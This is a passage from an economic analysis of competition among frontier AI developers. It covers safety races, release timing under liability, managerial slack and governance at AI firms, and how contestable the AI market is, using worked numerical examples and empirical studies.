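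The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

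The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. By the same coefficients, a lead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice by a player who had just made one. The evidence on imitation is stronger and fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm does what it expects the other to do. But every race had two players, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment did not test the effects of a shared disaster or of more competitors.

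### Lasting leads, new money and useful safety

Racing is most attractive if the winner keeps its lead. According to RAND, an American research institute, some expect rivals to invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappears, while others think a leader could stay ahead permanently. If a head start improved the odds of winning only half as much as Gan assumes, three racing developers would spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent rather than 75 per cent. Leads in the current market look temporary, since developers keep overtaking one another. But developers' decisions depend on what they expect from later models, and some may expect the final lead to be permanent.

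A new developer can also increase the total resources available. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce in the short run, but investors can supply more money. Suppose three developers each have $20 billion and spend 10 per cent of it on safety, for a total of $6 billion. A fourth arrives with another $20 billion, and the fiercer race leads all four to cut the safety share to 8 per cent. Safety spending rises to $6.4 billion, while other spending rises from $54 billion to $73.6 billion. If the four had to share the original $60 billion, safety spending would fall to $4.8 billion. The public could be worse off even if safety spending rises, because the extra safety research has to keep up with much faster development.

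Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down. Even a developer in a hurry has reason to pay for techniques that make its model more useful as well as safer. Accidents can also cause delays, as developers' pauses in 2026 showed. The race models therefore apply best to precautions that delay a model or make it weaker, such as long tests before release and strict limits on what an agent may do. Rivalry may shift safety research away from such precautions and towards methods that also improve the product. Counting safety researchers would not detect this shift.

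### What a monopolist still gets wrong

A developer without rivals has no prize to lose to a competitor and bears all the danger to the industry's profits. In Gan's formula, N is then 1, and the monopolist chooses the same slow pace that a common rule would set. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two rivals always advance at least as far before stopping as a monopolist would.

But the monopolist stops only when its own expected loss from going on equals its expected gain. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could raise its value by 3 per cent with a more capable model. It would build the model if the chance of a ruinous catastrophe was below 3 per cent. With a rival, the same model might raise its value by 5 per cent, because it would also win some of the rival's customers, and the developer would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. If the catastrophe would also cost outsiders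 $10 trillion, the monopolist's $30 billion gain would justify a risk of less than 0.3 per cent. Even if customers gained as much as the firm, the limit would be only about 0.5 per cent. In this example, consolidation lowers the accepted risk from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, which is less than half of the reduction needed to reach the level justified for the public as a whole.

A monopolist could also be too slow. It ignores any benefit customers would get from an earlier model beyond what they pay for it, and in Gan's example it would make them wait more than five years for scientific help that competing developers would deliver in 18 months. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger, which Gan assumes rather than estimates.

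A merger of all American developers would not end the race if a foreign developer remained close behind. The merged firm would be one of two rivals, and in Polborn's model two is the most dangerous number when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the value of winning. The firm would also have to judge a competitor whose unreleased models might be harder to observe than those of the companies it had absorbed.

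## When to release a risky model: one developer against two

A developer that has finished an AI model must choose when to release it. Releasing early brings in revenue sooner and shows whether the model is safe, but other people bear much of the harm if it isn't. Choi and colleagues compare how a monopolist and two rivals make this choice.

### The release rule for a single developer

Suppose first that a monopolist decides once whether to release its model. If the model is safe, the developer earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, it causes an accident that costs society D, of which the developer pays L in liability. Let λ be the chance that the model is unsafe. The developer's expected profit from releasing it is (1 − λ) − λL, which is positive when

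λ < 1/(1 + L).

Society gains 1 + C from a safe model and loses D from an unsafe one, so it benefits on average when

λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

The two thresholds are equal when L = D/(1 + C). A developer that receives half the benefit of a safe model should therefore pay for half the harm from an unsafe one. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some models that are worth releasing.

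Suppose a safe model earns the developer $1 billion and gives consumers another $1 billion, while an unsafe one does $20 billion of damage. Society then gains from release only if the risk that the model is unsafe is below 9.1 per cent, and a liability of $10 billion gives the developer the same threshold. If the developer would pay only $2 billion, it releases the model at any risk up to 33 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, it expects to make $100 million, while the expected loss to society is $4.6 billion. The $10 billion liability is ten times the profit from a safe model, so a developer with few assets might be unable to pay it.

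### Testing first or learning from release

Choi and colleagues then add a second period. A developer that releases its model now learns by the end of the first period whether it is safe, and can withdraw it if it isn't. Alternatively, the developer can spend the first period testing the model internally and release it later if the test finds nothing wrong. The test never fails a safe model, but it catches an unsafe one only with probability β. If both periods count equally, the two options are worth

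release now: 2(1 − λ) − λL

test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L.

Releasing now is better when it is profitable and λ is below 1/(1 + βL). The table applies these formulas to a liability of $10 billion.

| Chance that the test catches an unsafe model | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Risk below 11.1% | Risk of 11.1% to 33.3% | Risk above 33.3% |
| 30% | Risk below 16.7% | At no level of risk | Risk above 16.7% |

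A monopolist may have good reason to release a model early even when it expects to lose money at first. If the risk is 10 per cent, it expects to lose $100 million in the first period, but it then knows whether the model is safe and faces no further liability. If it relied on the 80 per cent test instead, one unsafe model in five would pass, at an expected cost of $200 million. It therefore expects $800 million from releasing now and $700 million from testing first. If liability is set at the right level, immediate release is also better for society.

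With a liability of only $2 billion, the same monopolist would release its model immediately at any risk up to 38 per cent, while society would want immediate release only up to 11 per cent. A developer with no rivals has time to test, but it won't use that time if it pays for too little of the harm.

### A rival that might go first

Now suppose there are two developers. If both release in the same period, they share the customers equally, and each takes half the profit or liability it would have had alone. If only one releases in the first period and its model proves safe, it keeps more than half the customers when the other releases. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. A developer can improve its model with data from users, its best model can help build the next one, and customers find it costly to switch.

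The developers' risks are also correlated, because they build their models in similar ways. In the first example, each model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and the correlation is one half. There is therefore an 85.5 per cent chance that both models are safe, and each developer has a 4.5 per cent chance of having the only safe model. The test is perfect, liability is $10 billion, and a developer that goes first with a safe model keeps 75 per cent of the customers.

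If both developers wait, each expects 0.855 × $500 million + 0.045 × $1 billion, or about $473 million. If both release now, each expects the same second-period profit but also bears half of a $100 million first-period loss, which leaves about $423 million. The table shows all four payoffs for this example and two others, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

| One developer's expected profit, $ million | Large first-mover advantage | Small first-mover advantage | Weaker test, identical risks |
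|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 473 | 473 | 110 |
| Both release now | 423 | 423 | 130 |
| It releases, its rival waits | 586 | 458 | 46 |
| It waits, its rival releases | 259 | 387 | 214 |
| Outcome | Both release | Both release or both wait | Both wait |

In the first column, each developer does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. The expected loss to society is $200 million, even though liability is at the level that would make a monopolist behave correctly. A merged firm that kept both models would wait.

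Higher liability could also prevent this race. By the same formulas, liability of about $13.3 billion would be enough to make both developers wait at a risk of 10 per cent. But a monopolist facing that liability, with a perfect test available, would wait at any risk above 7 per cent, although immediate release would be better for society at risks up to 9.1 per cent. The right liability therefore depends on the number of developers, and a court or legislature might need to lower it after a merger.

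### Fear of missing out

In the second column, a developer that goes first keeps only 60 per cent of the customers. Each developer prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by fear of missing out. The race can happen because a developer that releases alone bears the whole first-period loss, while two that release together share it. With a perfect test, both developers might therefore release early with half the first-mover advantage that would make them certain to do so. In the example, early release by both is possible if the first mover keeps more than 56 per cent of the customers and certain above 62 per cent. Between those figures, the developers could avoid the race if each trusted the other to wait.

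Similarity between the models also makes a race more likely. If one model is safe, a similar one probably is too, so both developers expect to compete in the second period, when it helps to have gone first. At a risk of 10 per cent, moving from independent to identical risks only lowers the share that makes a race certain from 62.3 to 61.1 per cent. The effect is largest when safe models are rare. If each model had a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe and liability were only $1 billion, the share would fall from 99 to 72 per cent.

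A better test doesn't always prevent a race. Suppose the risks are identical, each model has a 12 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the customers. If the test catches 75 per cent of unsafe models, the two developers together do best by releasing immediately. If it catches 90 per cent, they would do better to wait, but they still release immediately.

Choi and colleagues do not estimate the size of the first-mover advantage. Customers adopt new AI models quickly, which suggests that the advantage is small, but it could grow as AI agents learn their users' habits and become harder to replace.

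### Waiting for the other to go first

In the third column of the table, the risk is 14.5 per cent, the test catches 75 per cent of unsafe models, and the two models are either both safe or both unsafe. Each developer could therefore learn whether its own model is safe by watching its rival's release, without risking an accident itself. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and expect $221 million between them. A single early release would raise the total to $260 million. A merged firm would release at least one model immediately, so a merger would speed up release here, whereas it delayed release in the first example.

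Whether the public would benefit from faster release depends on how much harm an unsafe model does. If the damage is $20 billion, society gains slightly from early release. Above about $21 billion, society is better off if both developers wait. What Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry is too little from the developers' point of view, but the public should welcome it if an accident would be harmful enough.

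Developers can also have a reason to wait when their risks are independent. If a rival's model is likely to prove unsafe, the rival may soon have to leave the market, and a developer that waited could then serve all the customers.

Choi and colleagues show how these problems change with the level of risk when liability equals the profit from a safe model. If the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the customers, their formulas give the following ranges.

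| Chance that a model is unsafe | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Both developers release too early |
| 60% to 73% | Too few release, because each waits for the other |
| Above 73% | None, since neither would release early even if they coordinated |

When the risk is below 50 per cent, both developers release immediately, which also maximises their joint profit. Racing becomes less attractive as risk rises, because the first-period loss grows and a developer is less likely to have a safe model that can benefit from its head start. Each range shows where a problem can occur, and whether it does depends on how good the test is and how similar the models are. The percentages are high because liability is so low. The ranges exclude races caused only by fear of missing out.

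### What the comparison leaves out

The most important assumption is that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model and stop the harm. It can't do this if people have already downloaded the model or used it to design a weapon. Early release then loses its value as an experiment, because the developer can't act on what it learns. In the monopoly example with a 10 per cent risk and an 80 per cent test, the developer would then expect to lose $100 million in each period by releasing now, so it would test first. The assumption also conflicts with Choi and colleagues' proposal for public support of models that anyone can download, which would reduce the first-mover advantage but couldn't be recalled if unsafe.

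In this theory, testing reveals a fault but doesn't help to fix it, and developers cannot spend money to make their models safer. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* instead assumes that a model improves with development time, which gives a developer another reason to wait.

With only two periods, a developer also cannot punish a rival for releasing early. Fudenberg and Koh found that rivals who can keep responding to each other sometimes hold back. The analysis also covers only two firms. With more developers, each would bear a smaller share of the first-period loss if all released together, which might strengthen the fear of missing out. But each would also have fewer customers to gain.

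The main analysis has no price competition. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profit per customer slightly, in some cases developers raced under a wider range of conditions. A larger reduction can have the opposite effect. In the first column of the payoff table, a 30 per cent reduction would lead one developer to release now and the other to wait, because if both released early, they would earn low profits for two periods.

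Developers can also release a model to a few customers first. In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, cite it as an example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyses early access for a bank that wants to repair its software before an attacker can use the same AI model to find its flaws. The best policy may be to withhold the model, give the bank a head start or release the model to everyone at once, depending on the benefits of wider access.

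### When the regulator can't see what the developer believes

Choi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the chance of an accident. Guerreiro and colleagues study a single developer that may be more optimistic than society, and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. Liability for the actual harm then fails to prevent harmful releases, even if the developer can pay it. Suppose the regulator in the first monopoly example thinks the risk is 20 per cent, while the developer believes it is 5 per cent. With a liability of $10 billion, the developer releases a model that the regulator would block. A liability above $19 billion would stop it. But that liability would also stop a developer whose model carried an 8 per cent risk in both its own view and the regulator's, even though releasing that model would benefit society.

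A tax on expected harm, paid before release, could in principle correct for the developer's optimism. But the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control release directly, which doesn't require knowing what the developer believes. If the uncertainty is large, the regulator requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or ban wider release. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator should allow it only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm at the outset.

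This policy is best according to society's beliefs, so if society's fears are excessive, a regulator that shares them would block useful models. The analysis also leaves out competition between developers, although a rule against release without approval would remove every covered developer's temptation to release first. Guerreiro and colleagues see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which provides for supervised trials before full release. The United States has relied more on liability after harm occurs, an approach they think works better when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two broadly agree about them.

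## Managers sheltered from competition

These models assume that developers always pursue profit, but a developer's managers may want other things. When no rival or owner forces managers to do better, they may forgo effort and cost savings, which economists call managerial slack. Hicks (1935) thought that monopolists would rather relax than strain for the last bit of profit, and wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". This lack of pressure could make an AI developer careless, but it would also let managers who worry about harm to outsiders pay for safety that earns the firm nothing.

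### Costs that rise without pressure

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had been measuring the wrong loss from monopoly. Two earlier studies had put the loss from monopolists' high prices at 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of US national income, but they assumed that every firm produced as cheaply as it could. If a third of the economy were monopolised and a lack of pressure raised costs there by only 0.3 per cent, the waste would come to 0.1 per cent of national income. Leibenstein thought the true figure was often much larger. He later put this kind of waste at up to 30 times the loss from misallocated resources, in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

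Much of the evidence came from advisers the International Labour Organization sent to factories in Asia. By rearranging workshops, reducing waste and changing how firms paid workers, they often cut unit costs by more than 25 per cent without new machinery. When advisers revisited some of the firms in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the managers had returned to the old methods. Managers also failed to copy successful changes from one part of a plant to another. Because these managers already knew the better methods, Leibenstein concluded that they lacked a motive to use them.

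These cases show that slack exists, but not that monopoly causes it. Leibenstein admitted that the firms might be unrepresentative, and some of them, such as the textile mills, may have had plenty of competitors. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts the fierce criticism of the article, led by George Stigler. Stigler objected that managers who choose comfort over profit aren't wasting anything, since they get something they value in return. His view of slack is useful for thinking about AI developers, because safety may be one of the things their managers value.

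### Why rivals might make managers work harder

Owners can't easily tell whether a manager worked hard or got lucky, but they can compare the manager's results with a rival's. Farrell's *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* gives an example with two production methods, each equally likely to be cheap or expensive. A manager can choose one at random or make the effort to examine one first, but the owners see only the final cost.

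Suppose the manager would otherwise earn $1 million. A monopolist can get the manager to examine its methods only by paying much more when costs are low, and a manager who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. By Farrell's formula, average pay rises to $2.13 million. If a rival's manager is examining the same methods, the owners can threaten a severe penalty for having high costs while the rival has low ones. A manager who examines the methods never incurs this penalty, so $1.65 million is enough. If the examination is worth $1 million to the owners, a firm with a rival will pay the extra $650,000 for it, but a monopolist won't pay the extra $1.13 million. Owners of AI developers that face similar technical problems could compare their safety testing in the same way, provided they can see the results.

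Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, described another way in which rivals limit slack. When costs fall throughout an industry, profit-maximising firms expand and prices drop, so managers have less room to slack off than if only their own firm's costs had fallen. But Hart assumed that managers care only about the worst that could happen to them. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, showed that competition can increase slack when managers have other preferences.

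Competition also changes how much a manager's effort is worth to the owners. In Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997), competition makes bankruptcy more likely, which frightens managers into working harder, but it also reduces profits, which can make hard work less worth paying for. Suppose hard work raises the chance of low costs from 50 to 90 per cent and is as unpleasant for the manager as losing $2 million. The manager would lose $10 million if the firm closed, which can happen only if costs stay high. These figures and the rest of the table are invented, and amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

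| | No rivals | A few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of closure if costs stay high | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Bonus for low costs needed to get hard work | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected bonus payment | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Extra profit if costs are low | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected extra profit from hard work | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Do the owners pay for hard work? | No | Yes | No |

A monopolist's manager has no fear of closure, so the bonus needed to make him work hard is too expensive for the owners. With a few rivals, the manager has some fear of closure and a smaller bonus is enough. With many rivals, the bonus needed is smaller still, but lowering costs adds too little profit to justify paying it. Effort need not fall at this point, because the manager would work hard without any bonus if the chance of closure rose to 50 per cent. *The Effect of Product Market Competition* (Cuñat and Guadalupe,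 2005) suggests that effort might also hold up because competition raises the reward for taking customers from rivals.

Owners seem to offer managers stronger incentives where competition is stronger. *Product Market Competition, Managerial Incentives, and Firm Valuation* (Beiner, Schmid and Wanzenried, 2004) studied 156 listed Swiss firms and found that those facing more competition generally paid their managers more in shares relative to cash. The data cover a single year, so the link may have other causes. Pay in shares also rewards managers only for raising the share price. It gives an AI developer's managers a reason to fix faults that drive customers away, but it could make them less willing to protect outsiders at the firm's expense.

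### Banks, takeover laws and hospitals

Berger and Hannan (1998) tested the quiet-life idea on about 5,000 US banks in the 1980s. Banks in more concentrated local markets had higher costs than comparable banks elsewhere, and these extra costs were several times as large as the loss from the banks' market power over prices. The comparison is uncertain because concentrated markets may differ in other ways that make banking expensive.

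Other economists have studied managers who became safer from their own shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed business combination laws, which made it harder for a hostile buyer to take over a company and replace its managers. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) could therefore compare, say, two New York factories that faced the same local economic conditions, one owned by a company protected by a new Delaware law and the other by a company incorporated in a state without such a law.

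Bertrand and Mullainathan used about 224,000 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, wages at protected companies rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and about 4 per cent for office workers. The chance that a factory would close in a given year fell by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 9 per cent, and the chance that a factory was new fell by about 2 points, from an average of between 6 and 7 per cent. Companies did not grow, and their productivity and return on capital declined. Managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more factories. These managers seem to have avoided the unpleasant work of closing old factories and the hard work of starting new ones, and Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that they may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with their workers.

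If competition disciplines managers, the laws should have had less effect in competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, found that operating performance fell significantly after the laws only in uncompetitive industries, and that wages and overheads rose only there. This suggests that either strict owners or strong rivals can keep managers from slacking, and that managers can relax when they have neither.

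But the laws may not have sheltered managers much. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, point out that a law's effect depended on the state's other takeover laws, on court decisions and on the defences a company already had. When they re-examined nine earlier studies and allowed for these differences, the conclusions changed substantially. They also argue that many identifiable companies lobbied for the laws, so the laws weren't outside events for those companies. Executives at Greyhound, for example, practically wrote Arizona's. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found such narrow lobbying reassuring, because it meant that broad economic trends were unlikely to have produced the laws. But it also makes the lobbying companies poor test cases.

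*The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker 2025) goes further and finds "scant evidence" of any consistent effect. One explanation is that boards could already defend themselves with a poison pill, which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by letting other shareholders buy shares at a discount. If so, the laws added little protection, and we can learn little from them about how sheltered managers behave. Such managers may still choose a quiet life, but this famous evidence for it is weaker than it once seemed.

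English hospitals provide a better test of competition itself. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) interviewed doctors and managers at about 100 public hospitals and scored how well each hospital set targets, monitored performance and dealt with poor staff. Bad management might itself attract or repel rivals, so they used differences in hospital numbers that came from politics. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they expect a close election, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management. One more rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average hospital past about 15 per cent of the others. This is consistent with Gaynor and colleagues' finding that death rates were lower where hospitals competed at fixed prices.

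### Neglect and generosity

Slack can make an AI developer less safe even if everyone there wants it to be safe. Managers might introduce careful checks after an accident and then let them lapse, as the factories did when their advisers left. They might fix a weakness in one product without looking for it in the others. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies' factories grew older on average. A sheltered AI developer might keep old models running on security software that nobody has reviewed for years. Good procedures also require managers to tell powerful colleagues when their work isn't ready, and managers who want a quiet life avoid that kind of conflict.

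Slack could also slow a developer down. A manager in no hurry to launch a model unintentionally gives testers more time, though the testers need a reason to use that time.

Managers who want to protect outsiders can afford to when they control rents. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition discourages ethical conduct whenever misconduct lowers costs. If some firms employ children and charge less as a result, their competitors must do the same or lose business. Shleifer also assumed that people spend more on ethical conduct when they are richer, so a manager whose profits shrink will spend less on it. In the long run, though, competition makes societies richer, which may make people less tolerant of misconduct.

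For the monopolist in the earlier example, adding the $5 misuse check, which no buyer valued, would cut profit from $400 million to $306 million. A chief executive who owned 5 per cent of the shares would bear less than $5 million of that loss. Other shareholders would bear the rest, and customers would pay $2.50 more per unit. According to figures that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, about 90 per cent of chief executives at large listed companies owned less than 5 per cent of the shares. A manager who can spend other people's money can act on conscience at little personal cost, but can also spend it on private jets and reckless projects.

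Bertrand and Mullainathan's takeover results offer one clue about what sheltered managers choose. Apart from the managers' own quiet life, the clearest gains went to employees. Office staff gained more than factory workers, and the number of office staff grew by about a tenth. If managers are most generous to the people they see every day, strangers whom a cyberattack might harm are a low priority. The leaders of some AI developers may be unusual, since they have worried publicly about catastrophe for years. Still, paying safety researchers generously would raise safety spending without necessarily making AI safer.

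### Who controls an AI developer

Frontier developers can shelter their managers from shareholders in several ways. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights, so no hostile buyer can remove him. Anthropic set up a trust to elect a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board.

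None of these arrangements protects a developer from its competitors. If Giroud and Mueller are right, the arrangements would make little difference in a fiercely competitive market and much more after consolidation. That could be good or bad for safety, because Zuckerberg's votes would protect a decision to release a dangerous model as much as a decision to delay it. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance several interests is also a weak guarantee for outsiders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

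A stock market listing exposes managers to more pressure unless they control the votes. In the example, the company would be worth $306 million with the check and $400 million without it. A buyer could therefore pay $350 million, abandon the check and make $50 million. Nobody is likely to buy a company worth $1.2 trillion in this way, but large shareholders could demand the same change, and managers paid in shares would gain from agreeing. Managers who control the votes can resist such demands, but whether this is useful or harmful may depend on the stage of the company's life. In their survey of takeover defences, Karpoff and Wittry report that the costs and benefits vary between firms and over a firm's life, so evidence from established manufacturers may not apply to a young AI company.

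Employees and investors can also overrule the people formally in charge. In November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors had left. The threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them. After consolidation, employees would have fewer places to go, which would strengthen a board that wanted more caution. It would also strengthen a board that wanted less, because safety researchers could no longer threaten to join a more careful competitor.

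### When the managers change

Safety spending that depends on managers' preferences can end when those managers leave. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that control will pass to people who don't share the present managers' concern for outsiders, the spending has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. Spending that customers or regulators require would be more likely to survive a change of chief executive.

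How a developer becomes dominant may also affect who runs it. If it won by taking risks that its rivals refused, the rents would go to the managers least inclined to spend them on outsiders. A merger might instead put the more cautious company's managers in charge, but the negotiators would have many other reasons for choosing either team.

Consolidation also makes more depend on one management team. Suppose each team has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to spend rents on protecting outsiders. With four independent developers, the chance that at least one team is willing rises to 94 per cent, but the chance that all four are is only 6 per cent. If one careful developer can produce research that the others adopt, four developers are better than one, provided that competition leaves the careful one enough money to do it. A single developer is better for the public if the danger depends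 on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model.

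## The threat of entry to a dominant developer

Managers sheltered from competition can relax, or be generous to outsiders, only while nobody can take their customers. Some economists have argued that the possibility of entry alone restrains even a single seller. If they are right, consolidation would raise AI prices less than expected from the fall in the number of developers, and a dominant developer would have little rent to spend on safety.

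### Entering, undercutting and leaving

A contestable market is one that firms can enter freely and leave at no cost. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) presented the theory, which Baumol had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. For a market to be contestable, a newcomer must be able to produce as cheaply as the incumbent, and buyers must consider its product just as good. The newcomer must also be able to recover its entry costs when it leaves, and have time to make money before the incumbent cuts its price.

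The monopolist in the earlier example sells 20 million units at $80 with a unit cost of $60. If it earns this $400 million margin every year and pays $300 million a year to rent chips, it keeps a monopoly rent of $100 million. A newcomer could rent the same chips, charge $79 and take every customer, earning $99 million a year. If the incumbent took three months to respond, the newcomer would make about $25 million, return the chips and leave. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The incumbent can prevent it only by charging $70, the price at which it sells 30 million units and just covers its costs.

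Waste also attracts newcomers, because a firm that avoids it can charge less. Perfect contestability would therefore eliminate managerial slack as well as rent. Baumol offered it as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. *William Baumol and Contestability* traces the theory to his work for the telephone monopoly AT&T, which he advised for three decades, and describes how others later used it to justify deregulation and even to defend monopolies.

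### Money a newcomer can't get back

Stiglitz (1987) showed in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* that this discipline can disappear if entry requires even a small sunk cost, money that a firm can't recover when it leaves. Suppose the newcomer must spend $1 million on advertising, and the incumbent can cut its price overnight. A price war would push the price down to $60, and the newcomer would lose its $1 million. Foreseeing this, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging $80. If the incumbent needed three months to respond, only a sunk cost above about $25 million would keep the newcomer out.

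Sunk costs protect the incumbent even if they don't last long. Stiglitz considered a monopolist whose plant wears out after T years. A rival could build its own plant shortly before then and take over the market when the old one closed. The monopolist prevents this by building a replacement early, every τ years, where

e^(rτ) = 1 + r × F × e^(rT) / R.

Here F is the cost of a plant, R is yearly revenue minus running costs, and r is the interest rate. Suppose the plant is an AI model that costs $10 billion to train, lasts two years and earns $8 billion a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

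| | No threat of entry | Threat of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time between new models | 24 months | 17 months |
| Price | Monopoly price | Monopoly price |
| Value of the business just after it pays for a model | $34.8 billion | $14.5 billion |

In Stiglitz's model, the threat of entry destroys most of the monopolist's profit. Customers don't benefit, because every plant is equally good. A newer AI model would usually be better than the old one, so customers would gain something from faster replacement.

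Stiglitz also found that a newcomer with slightly lower running costs may drive the incumbent out. One monopolist then replaces another, and the price hardly falls. More potential newcomers can even discourage entry, since each expects that another firm would soon displace it.

### Southwest at the other airport

Airlines once looked like a good example of contestability because they can sell a plane or move it to another route. But as Stiglitz pointed out, they can't recover what they spend on advertising and route planning. In early tests, potential rivals held down fares less than actual ones did.

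Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied the expansion of Southwest, a low-cost US airline, between 1993 and 2004. When Southwest already served the airport at one end of a route and began operating at the other, its chance of starting flights between them rose about seventyfold, to 18.5 per cent per quarter. Southwest came to serve both ends of 704 routes in this way, and had started flying 533 of them by the end of 2004.

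By the time Southwest was operating at the airports at both ends of a route, the major airlines' fares on that route were 17 per cent lower than two to three years earlier. They were 24 per cent lower if Southwest then did not fly the route for at least three quarters, and 29 per cent lower once it had flown the route for at least three quarters. More than half of Southwest's effect on fares therefore came before its first flight on the route. Lower costs at the airports do not explain the cuts, because fares fell relative to those on the same airlines' other routes from the same airports.

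These results show that a credible threat of entry matters, but they contradict perfect contestability. In a perfectly contestable market, fares would already have been at cost, and neither Southwest's arrival at the second airport nor its first flight on the route would have changed them. The airlines' motive is unclear. They seem to have cut fares less before entry on routes that Southwest was certain to enter, which suggests that they were trying to keep it out of other routes. But Goolsbee and Syverson's estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal cuts.

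Incumbent airlines lowered fares when Southwest entered a route, or even just threatened to, but Prince and Simon (2015) found that their flights also became less punctual. The airlines may have cut costs to prepare for a price war. An AI developer facing a cheap newcomer might similarly lower its price and spend less on preventing errors.

### How open the frontier is

Counts of developers make frontier AI look open to entry, but they may overstate how many firms could challenge a dominant developer. The number of firms developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. According to the OECD, the number of firms offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in the three years to April 2026, and a model typically held such a position for only a few months. But a cheap model can offer the best performance at its price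 without being among the most capable, so fewer than eight firms may be able to challenge a dominant developer.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. But much of that spending is sunk, unlike in the kind of entry Baumol described. A developer can resell chips or rent them out, but it can't recover the computing time it has used for training. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and research showing that such costs were doubling or tripling every year. At that rate, a comparable model in 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion, before counting staff and failed experiments.

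A trained model is also hard to sell for what it cost, since models become outdated within months. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion, and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with it. A developer that leaves the market can therefore recover some of its costs, but probably not all.

Newcomers also depend on a few suppliers, some of which are rivals. According to figures the OECD cites, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market in 2023 for graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Newcomers can also find it hard to raise money. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI insisted that new investors not back its rivals. Customers now switch models easily, but the OECD warns that security concerns could make switching more expensive as firms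 build AI agents into their computer systems.

Entry is much easier with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A firm can rent chips by the hour, sell access to the model and stop whenever it likes, which is close to hit-and-run entry. A dominant developer's power over price therefore depends on how far these models lag behind its own. In November 2024, several open-weight models were better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 20 months earlier. Judging by the ratings that Korinek and Vipra report, users would have preferred an answer from OpenAI's best model to one from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 about 60 per cent of the time. The OECD found in 2026 that open models were still lowering the cost of entry.

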